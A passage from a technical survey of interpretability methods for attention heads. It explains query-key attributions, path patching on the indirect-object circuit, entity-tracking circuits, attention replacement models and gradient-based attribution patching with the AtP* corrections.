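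$$a_{t,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \Big(\sum_i f_{t,i}\, v_i + b + e_t\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_j f_{s,j}\, v_j + b + e_s\Big)$$

Multiplied out, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position, plus terms that involve the bias and the errors. The term for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{f_{t,i}\, f_{s,j}\; v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

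Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. The factor $v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j$ depends only on the head's weights and the feature dictionary, so it is the same wherever the two features occur. The activations vary by position, so a pair contributes strongly only where both features are active and the weights connect them. A negative term reduces the attention score.

With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and examine the largest.

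### Which heads carried an edge

Explaining one head's score is useful only if that head mattered, and a transcoder graph does not show which heads contributed to an edge. If two features are ten layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, then at each layer a path between them can pass through any one of the heads or skip attention. That gives $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, combinations, without counting the different positions a path could pass through on the way.

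Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads side by side but never through a chain of them. It has three parts, which travel through attention, the MLP layer and the residual connection. For a source feature $i$ at position $s$ and a target feature $j$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$ is

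$$f_{s,i}\, f_{t,j}\; u_j^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_i\; A^h_{t,s}$$

where $u_j$ is the vector of the target feature. They call this the head loading of the edge. It measures the value route with the attention weight taken as given. The analyst uses head loadings to find the heads that carried an edge and then uses QK attributions to find out why those heads attended to that position.

This arrangement loses some of the linearity that transcoders provide. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer's nonlinear step, but with residual stream features, the original MLP remains between one layer's features and the next. Kamath and colleagues use gradients to attribute through this MLP, so the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the given prompt. They also tried two designs that keep the transcoders and add features for the attention layers, but in both, reconstruction errors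 accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" from its first occurrence to the final "Aunt". The QK attributions suggest that these heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the 3 to 10 percent of heads with high loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names, even though the values were unchanged and "Sally" was still available to copy. This is good evidence for the query-key route in particular, since removing the features from the residual stream would also have changed the values. The experiment had to alter many heads, perhaps because later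 heads compensate when one stops attending.

They then traced how "Sally" came to carry the information that it was an aunt's name. Most of the strong edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" run through one set of heads, whose attention scores come mainly from "first name" features at the query and "title preceding name" features at the key. These heads do the same thing as the previous-token head in the cat prompt, but the attributions trace their scores to content instead of distance.

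One attention score can also contain several independent matches. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", the "Mary" feature at the query matches the "token after Mary" feature at the key, and the "name of aunt/uncle" features at both positions match each other. The cross terms are weak, so the score comes mainly from these two separate matches.

The second case is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude answers "B". The earlier graph traced this to "B" features in the list of options but didn't show how the model picked that option over the others. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. The bias on the query side makes these heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and they do so more strongly when the context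 calls for a multiple-choice answer.

The intervention suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and, in two further versions, added them to the tokens of option A or option C. The resulting changes in the model's answer supported the proposed mechanism. Each intervention covered a span of tokens, from the content of one option to the beginning of the next option's content, so the results are not evidence about a single position. They also do not explain how the model recognized 1945 as correct. The graph points to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

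In the third case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. A "plausible properties of things" feature is active in the yellow prompt and a "discordant statements" feature in the red one. Both receive strong input from "banana", and the input features show few differences that would explain the different results. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the color of a banana and compares it with the color in the question.

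The two cases differ in which heads carry the information. Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Pairing "banana" with yellow raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing it with red does the opposite. A graph that sums over all heads between "banana" and the color would hide the step that distinguishes the two answers.

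Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the query inputs of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was also enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads required stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

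The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The query features represent numbers separated by an interval of 5, and they match "5" but not "6". The pattern also appears in the head weights, where the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. These eigenvalues don't depend on any prompt, position or feature dictionary, so they are one of the more direct links between weights and behavior in these cases. Kamath and colleagues still call their account of these heads preliminary because they don't know how many kinds of property the heads can check.

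### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a single score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. So explaining why a head attended to one token may also require explaining why it didn't attend to others. Kamath and colleagues compute both positive and negative attributions for all positions, but have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory effects. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already reported that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend strongly to any one token, although its tracing followed only positive terms.

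Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for competition between positions by explaining the attention weight after the softmax. They break a head's query-key matrix into paired directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. Each earlier component's output along one direction is a candidate signal. They rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. When they test a signal on the key side, they remove it at all the competing positions at once, so a signal that raises every score equally gets no credit.

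This makes the circuits much smaller. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, an earlier version that used a linear substitute for the softmax gave circuits with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges on average, compared with 87 nodes and 215 edges for the new version. The method needs no counterfactual prompt or trained feature dictionary, but it relies on a heuristic threshold and does not trace what led an MLP layer to write a signal. An automated test found interpretable descriptions for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small and 31 percent in Gemma.

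Franco and colleagues also found that GPT-2 uses different signals depending on the order of the two names. When the recipient comes second, several heads mark that name as the second item in a parallel pair, and a later head uses this mark to attend to it. When the recipient comes first, the same later head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A head can thus serve the same purpose on two prompts while its query-key route responds to different information in each.

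### Position inside the score

Kamath and colleagues derive their formula for attention without rotary embeddings. With rotary embeddings, the matrix between the two features becomes $W_Q^\top R^{\,s-t} W_K$, so the same feature pair contributes differently at different distances. They say the method extends to models with rotary embeddings, but their case studies leave out positional information. Position matters in the Aunt Sally prompt if the text mentions several people with titles, because "Sally" should attend to the most recent title, and a match between "first name" and "title preceding name" does not distinguish one title from another.

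Franco and colleagues account for rotary embeddings by applying the rotations to the token vectors before the head's matrix acts on them. This lets them compute the right score with one fixed matrix per head, but it also makes the positional effect part of the signals. If the same text moves further along in the context, the total score between two tokens stays the same, but how it is divided among the directions generally changes.

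Models can also represent order as ordinary content. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of nine objects in labeled boxes and asked which box held an object such as the jam. An attention head can find the right box from the object's identity or from its place in the list, for instance by matching "the jam came second" with "this is the second box".

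To separate the two, Lee and colleagues average the products of query and key vectors over cases where one property matches and over cases where it doesn't, then subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

If the two groups differ only in this property, the difference between them isolates the part of query-key space that detects it. Order usually takes up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either the order part or the identity part between the correct box's key and another box's key moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

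Because a score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can also divide it into an order part, an identity part and a remainder that the proposed properties don't explain. The method finds only properties that the researcher already knows to test for. In experiments with small artificial models, it also failed to recover the right dimensions when two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had.

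### The same head on other text

A mechanism found on one prompt does not necessarily describe what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining a head across a large text sample and computing query-key and value attributions for any pair of tokens. They returned to a head from the multiple-choice case and found no multiple-choice questions among its top examples. The head appears to have a broader role, which is to match content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce such content, and then copy it. It does this, for instance, when the model classifies sentiment or continues a dialogue.

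Other heads perform several unrelated functions. One head in an early layer helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. The feature attributions suggested that the head recognizes years by simply matching "1" with a three-digit ending, but when Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

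Their most instructive example for attribution by position is a head that attends to things that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", with one foreign city in each list. In 98 percent of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights produce this pattern. The average cosine similarity between a country and its own cities is 0.17 in the residual stream but −0.47 after the query and key projections.

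In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with an attention weight of 0.87. The QK attributions showed an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had put the Zambian feature there after attending from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08. The median for the other African countries was 0.27, so the head usually attended to "a" more from those countries than from Zambia, though often much less than from Ivory Coast. An attribution to the token "a" would identify the right position but would be misleading about the cause, because the relevant information came from "chikumbuso".

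Luger and colleagues have so far examined one pair of tokens at a time. If a head follows a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B", this approach will miss that rule.

### Replacing the attention layer

All these methods explain behavior in terms of individual heads, although a mechanism may be spread over several. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* with multi-token transcoders, which extend transcoders to attention. An encoder computes a feature's activation at the source position, a learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns moves it to the destination, and a decoder writes it there. Each feature therefore has fixed weights on the heads, whereas the head loadings of Kamath and colleagues are specific to one edge on one prompt.

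Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Some features resembled induction and relied mainly on known induction heads. Another attended to surprising inputs, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. When each feature could use only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and the features were harder to interpret. This suggests that attention features are spread across heads, though Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary. The transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they cannot explain how those patterns arise.

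*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, to reproduce the output of an attention layer. Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, whereas weight-space methods split the original matrices. For Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active at each token. Each small head carries a single number along one direction, and groups of these heads share query and key weights. On the prompt "36+62=", three of the small heads carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond.

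He and colleagues report that about 25 percent of their learned units spread across several original heads. They warn that the attention pattern of one original head may be misleading in these cases, because it also reflects other computations in that head. Luger and colleagues suspect that features spread across heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. A learned unit that draws on several heads may reflect how the replacement was trained as well as how the original layer works.

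Complete replacement models combine Lorsa with transcoders, so attention has its own nodes in the graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs of this kind that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention node lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, so a user can follow both routes in the same graph. Luger and colleagues point out that, because the outputs are one-dimensional, these models divide a head that copies many different tokens into many units, even though it may be best understood as a single mechanism.

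## Path patching

In the cat prompt, the previous-token head affects the output both directly and through the induction head. Ordinary activation patching can't separate these effects, because it replaces the head's output and lets every later component respond. Path patching restricts the change to one connection. The experimenter chooses a sender, usually an attention head, and a receiver, which is the query, key or value input of a later head or the final residual stream. Only the receiver gets the sender's altered output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the effect of a connection $e$ on a prompt $x$ as

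$$s_e(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[e \leftarrow \tilde h_e]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ the output measure and $\tilde h_e$ the value that the connection carries on the counterfactual prompt.

### Four forward passes

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its counterfactual prompts keep the sentence but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to".

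Suppose the sender is head 7.9 (head 9 of layer 7, counting both from zero) and the receiver is the query of head 9.9, both at the final "to". The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the output of head 7.9 at the final "to".
2. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every head at every position.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving head 7.9 its output from pass 1 at the final "to" and every other head its output from pass 2. Let the MLP layers and normalization recompute. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute at the final "to".
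4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the query of head 9.9 at the final "to" with the one from pass 3. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

The effect of the path is the change in this logit difference between passes 2 and 4. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Without the frozen outputs in pass 3, the change in head 7.9 could also reach head 9.9 through a head in layer 8.

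Freezing the other heads also keeps the sender's change at its own position, since only attention moves information between positions. The sender must therefore write at the position where the receiver takes its input. For a query, this is the position whose output the receiver is computing. For a key or value, it is the earlier position the receiver reads from, and the receiver carries the effect to the later one. Elhage and colleagues had already named these three ways of combining heads query, key and value composition.

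If the receiver is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. This sense of "direct" is slightly broader than the one above, because it includes what the intervening MLP layers do with the sender's output.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, first testing all 144 heads as senders to the logits at the final "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These "name movers" attend to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these heads normally work against the right answer.

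To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receivers. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect. Patching all four paths at once moved some of the name movers' attention to the first "John". The team called these four S-inhibition heads, because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence.

The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so the next receivers were their values at that position. Patching paths to these values revealed two duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John", and two induction heads, which attend to "went", the token after it. Patching paths to the induction heads' keys at "went" then revealed previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

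| Heads | Act at | Read mainly from | Connection to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | logits |

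The S-inhibition heads' output contains two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from prompts that changed one signal or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference. Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, while $n$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names trade roles. The position signal therefore matters more than the name. It also seems to be relative, since patching from prompts with a longer beginning but the same distance between the two "Johns" left the logit difference almost unchanged.

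The induction heads supply part of this position signal. In the cat prompt, an induction head copies the token it reads, but here its output helps steer the name movers away from the first "John". The same weights can therefore serve different purposes in different circuits. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the signal.

The full circuit has 26 heads and includes 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs. When average activations replaced everything else, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. It also suggested how to make the model fail. If another sentence repeats "Mary" as well, repetition no longer singles out "John". GPT-2 preferred the wrong name on 23 percent of such prompts, compared with 0.7 percent normally.

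The circuit is still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They identified these "backup name movers" by repeating path patching after the removal. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps as large as 87 percent of the original logit difference.

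### What whole-head patching merges

Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 influence the S-inhibition heads' values and keys, with opposite effects on the logit difference. Patching the whole output of either duplicate-token head would combine the two effects and make the head look less important than each connection is.

Patching a whole head can also combine effects from different positions. Head 4.11 writes to the residual stream at every position, so replacing its output everywhere would change what later heads read from all of them. Patching only its connection to the induction heads' keys at "went" tests only the step in the proposed mechanism.

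Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths from input to output. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a residual stream. Its output is a sum in which the input $x$ appears four times, once for each path:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

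With the same input in all four places, this is the ordinary network. To test the claim that only some paths matter, the experimenter gives those paths the clean input and all others the counterfactual input. The output should then stay the same. The proportion explained is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the other paths patched}}{\text{average change with all paths patched}}$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the textbook account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. They patched only paths through the two induction heads, so an account that scores 0 percent does no better than ignoring those heads. In the textbook account, the queries and values depend only on the token embedding at their own position, and the keys depend only on the previous-token head. In a revised account, the queries and values depend on the current token, either directly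 or through any first-layer heads, and the keys depend on the preceding token through any first-layer heads.

| Input to the induction heads | Simple account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64% | 86% |
| Queries | 49% | 73% |
| Keys | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The large gains for values and queries show that the induction heads also use what first-layer heads write about the current token. The keys improved little because they draw on more than one earlier token. Allowing matches on up to three recent tokens raised the combined figure to 55 percent. One induction head also copies words that are generally likely to recur, whether or not the preceding tokens match. Adding the paths for this behavior raised the figure to 73.5 percent. Even in this small model, the two-head mechanism described earlier accounts for only part of what the induction heads do.

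### Tracking objects in boxes

More recent studies use path patching on tasks where a model must track changing facts. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* by Oh and Demberg (2026), Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt describes a swap between two boxes, and the model must say what one of those boxes contains. A model could update its record of all the boxes at the swap, or keep the original record and apply the swap only when it answers.

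Oh and Demberg patched queries and values separately, using counterfactual prompts that randomly assign the objects to the boxes. They found a chain of head groups connected alternately through queries and values. Heads related to the swap shape the queries of a second group, which finds the box to look up. A third group, at the final colon, receives the result through its values and shapes the queries of the heads that retrieve the object. Query connections link heads at the same position, and value connections move information between positions. The model retrieves the object from its original mention, which favors the second explanation.

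For each group they kept the 10 to 50 heads with the strongest effects, then pruned those that contributed less than 1 percent. They tested the result on 300 new prompts, counting an answer as correct if the right object had the highest logit among the candidates:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Circuit | Full model | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
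| Gemma-3 12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.38 |

Randomly chosen heads do about as well as guessing among three objects, so the circuits contain much of the mechanism. But accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the full model. In Gemma-2 9B, the average logit margin of the right object fell from 8.87 in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit.

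Another experiment supports the role of the third group of heads. Oh and Demberg took these heads' attention patterns from a prompt whose answer was in a different position and inserted them into the original run. This raised the logit of the object at that position in the original prompt by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed, the logit of the other prompt's answer rose by just 0.26. These heads therefore mainly determine which position the model attends to.

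Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied longer lists of boxes, with instructions to add, remove or move objects. They also found that models gather the relevant facts at the end instead of updating a record as they go. From the final token of the prompt, simple classifiers could identify the contents of the queried box with nearly 90 percent accuracy, but the locations of all the mentioned objects with less than 30 percent.

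Path patching in CodeLlama-13B gave four groups, which Tang and colleagues define by where the heads act and what they attend to:

- Group A acts at the last token and attends to the object that answers the question.
- Group B also acts at the last token, but attends to the box number in the question.
- Group C acts at that box number and attends to its earlier mention.
- Group D acts at the earlier mention and attends to the phrase that says what is in the box.

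Tang and colleagues traced one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects added later by a "put" instruction. The first circuit has 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads in groups A to D, and the second has 37, 20, 40 and 21. The circuits share few heads in groups C and D, yet when the researchers swapped groups between the circuits, swapping group D gave the best results. Different heads, and therefore different weights, can do the same job at different places in a prompt.

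### Aligned prompts and a sensible counterfactual

Like ordinary activation patching, all these experiments need pairs of prompts that match token by token. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects, and Tang and colleagues replaced each object with another single-token object. The role-based schemas described earlier relax this requirement for automatic searches.

Path patching results also depend on the choice of counterfactual. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues asked which heads GPT-2 small uses to continue a numerical range such as "30-". When they patched heads 5.6 and 6.1 with activations from a prompt containing another number, the probability of a numerical continuation stayed at about 88 percent. When they instead added noise to the number in the input to these heads, the probability fell to 82.5 and 83.9 percent. The two heads probably help to recognize that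 the text contains a number at all, which patching cannot reveal when both prompts contain one.

A good counterfactual is hard to find for some behaviors. Tang and colleagues could not trace removal instructions in the same way, because an object has to be in a box before it can be removed, and many replacements make the instruction impossible. The mechanism also has to prevent an answer, while researchers usually use patching to find a signal that produces one.

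They used classifiers and interventions on the residual stream instead, and found a signal at the removed object's token that suppresses the object for every box. This explains a mistake the models make. If the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt says to remove it from Box 0, the model should still list it in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84 percent of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent.

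Even with good prompts, a set of paths can pass the test without being complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behavior that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority reproduces the output perfectly, even if it leaves out other components that contribute to the vote.

### The number of paths

Exact patching needs a forward pass for each connection, which is slow even in GPT-2 small, and treating each token position separately makes it slower still. Oh and Demberg needed about 16 hours on one high-end GPU to patch Gemma-3 12B, even though they considered only attention heads and used short prompts.

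Testing fewer connections saves time. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) patches only pairs of heads from a set that earlier tests had found important. ACDC, an automated version of path patching, works backward from the output. It drops each connection whose effect falls below a threshold and searches further back only from those it keeps. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) note that the number of passes still grows with the size of the model. They also consider ACDC's results relatively poor. It scored 0.596 at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, while random guessing scores 0.5 and a method that learns which components to keep scored 0.692.

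Accelerated path patching, which Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *APP*, removes unpromising heads before path patching begins. It combines two quick pruning methods. The first scores heads by their weights and activations, and the second by their weights and the difference between their activations on clean and counterfactual prompts. Path patching then runs on the heads that either pruning method keeps. In tests on five tasks and four models, pruning cut the number of candidate heads by an average of 56 percent, and the whole procedure needed 60 to 93 percent less computation.

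The faster search is somewhat less accurate. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it found 19 heads that preserved 82 percent of the logit difference, while ordinary path patching found 21 heads that preserved 97 percent. In GPT-2 large, it recovered fewer than half of the heads that ordinary path patching found, and its circuit preserved 68 percent of the logit difference, compared with 93 percent. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary circuits may contain unnecessary heads, so a smaller circuit is not necessarily worse. The method still needs matched prompts, and their version leaves out the MLP layers.

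### Listing paths without intervening

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents Unpack, a method that lists paths from a single forward pass, with no patching, gradients or training. Unpack starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit, called its credit, and divides this credit among earlier components until it reaches the token embeddings. Credit can be positive or negative, so each path has a sign.

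If an attention head at position $t$ has credit $I$, the share of an earlier position $s$ is

$$I_s = I \cdot \frac{A_{t,s}\,(W_{OV}\,x_s)^\top d}{\sum_{s'} A_{t,s'}\,(W_{OV}\,x_{s'})^\top d}$$

where $d$ is the direction in which Unpack measures the output. A lower limit on the size of the denominator prevents the shares from becoming enormous when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Unpack then splits each share equally among the head's query, key and value. The query's credit stays at $t$, and the rest moves to $s$. Because the split is fixed in advance, the method can rank the components that feed a head's keys, but it does not measure whether the keys mattered more than the values.

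Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on 100 indirect-object prompts, ranking all earlier heads except those in layer 0 to look for the connections that Wang and colleagues had found. S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the name movers' queries and appeared every time. Among the inputs to the name movers' keys, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared only 48 percent of the time. Unpack also recovered the connections into the S-inhibition heads' values and the induction heads' keys, with median ranks between 1 and 3.

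Excluding layer 0 matters because its components receive a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. To identify this background contribution, Chen and colleagues compared the results with those from prompts containing three different names. On those prompts, the known circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of layer 0 components hardly changed. Unpack can list paths without a counterfactual, but Chen and colleagues needed one to tell which paths belong to the task. The list can also be incomplete, since Unpack drops paths with very little credit to keep their number manageable.

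### From a path to the weights

A path from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9 at the final "to" runs through head 7.9's value and output matrices and head 9.9's query matrix. Path patching measures the combined effect of these matrices at that position, but does not show which of their directions or entries produce that effect. It also does not separately score the MLP layers along the way, although GPT-2 small can't perform the indirect-object task without the MLP layers after the first.

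*The Same But Different* (2024) likewise notes that path patching by itself only identifies important heads. Wang and colleagues examined some weights separately, multiplying the residual stream at each name by a name mover's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding. For all three name movers, the original name was among the top five results more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They did not run the corresponding checks for the duplicate-token and induction heads.

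A component can also look important because it collects signals that other weights produce. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source by moving weights between models instead of activations between prompts. The method copies the weights of one head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, keeps the prompt the same, and measures to what extent an internal direction associated with following instructions reappears at a chosen position.

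The most promising sources were in early layers, while many middle-layer heads mainly combined and passed on signals from those sources. Copying weights between models gives more direct evidence about weights than a path does, but it requires two related models and can test only weights that differ between them. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output matrices. The copied weights act at every position, so the result does not show where in the prompt they took effect.

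## Gradient-based attribution across positions

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation at every position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, replaces these runs with an estimate. For an activation $z_t$ at position $t$, the estimated effect of patching is

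$$\hat I(z_t) = (z^*_t - z_t)^\top\, \nabla_{z_t} M$$

The edge scores described earlier use this formula, where $z_t$ is the clean activation, $z^*_t$ is the counterfactual activation, and the gradient comes from the clean prompt.

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations. A single backward pass gives all the gradients, because backpropagation computes the gradient at every position in every layer as it works back from the output to the embeddings. GPT-2 small has 144 head outputs at each position, or 1,296 for the nine-token cat prompt. Patching them one by one takes 1,296 runs, while attribution patching takes three passes. A longer prompt makes each pass slower but adds no passes, so scoring every component at every position became practical.

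Kramár and colleagues use the estimates as a filter and then patch the highest-ranked activations exactly. Exact patching reveals which activations the estimates ranked too high, but an activation ranked too low may never be patched, so false negatives are the more serious error.

### Saturated attention

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a softmax can respond quite differently to large ones. Suppose an attention head can read from two positions, whose keys score 10 and 0. The first position's attention weight is

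$$A = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 1} \approx 0.99995$$

Suppose the first key scores 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The two scores are then equal, so patching in this key lowers the weight to 0.5, a change of about 0.5. The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is $A(1-A) \approx 0.000045$, so the gradient predicts a change of $10 \times 0.000045 = 0.00045$, which is about 1,100 times too small.

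Swapping the two prompts makes the gradient overestimate the change instead. When both scores are 0, the derivative is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that raising one score to 10 will add 2.5 to the attention weight, although no attention weight can exceed 1.

Gradient estimates are less reliable for keys and queries than for values. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of its values, so the gradient gives the exact change in that output when a value is replaced, and errors arise only in later computation. Keys and queries are subject to the same later errors, but their effects must first pass through the softmax. When Kramár and colleagues compared estimated with true rankings in Pythia-12B, many of the false negatives were keys and queries whose replacement changed the attention weights considerably. Such false negatives are most likely in heads that attend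 almost entirely to one position, as some previous-token heads do.

### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues proposed two corrections, and called the combination AtP\*. The first recomputes the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. For a query at position $t$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat I(q_t) = (A^{\text{patched}}_t - A_t)^\top\, \nabla_{A_t} M$$

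where $A_t$ is the row of attention weights at $t$. In the example above, the estimate would now use the true change of 0.5. PEAP later applied the same idea to separate pairs of positions.

Keys take more work because every later position may attend to the key at position $s$, so the estimate has to add up the effects on all of them. Changing one score rescales all the other weights in its row by the same factor. Using this shortcut takes time proportional to the square of the prompt length, whereas recomputing every softmax from scratch for every key would take time proportional to the cube. The whole correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

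The second correction, GradDrop, addresses direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose an activation raises $M$ by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect. GradDrop runs one extra backward pass per layer, blocks the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the $-9.9$ gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average. If the software reuses intermediate results, GradDrop needs about half as many extra passes.

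Kramár and colleagues show the fall in false negatives in plots of true against estimated rank and do not summarize it in a single number. One test prompted the model for the country Barcelona is in, with Beijing as the counterfactual city. For the attention activations in Pythia-12B, both corrections reduced false negatives, and most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

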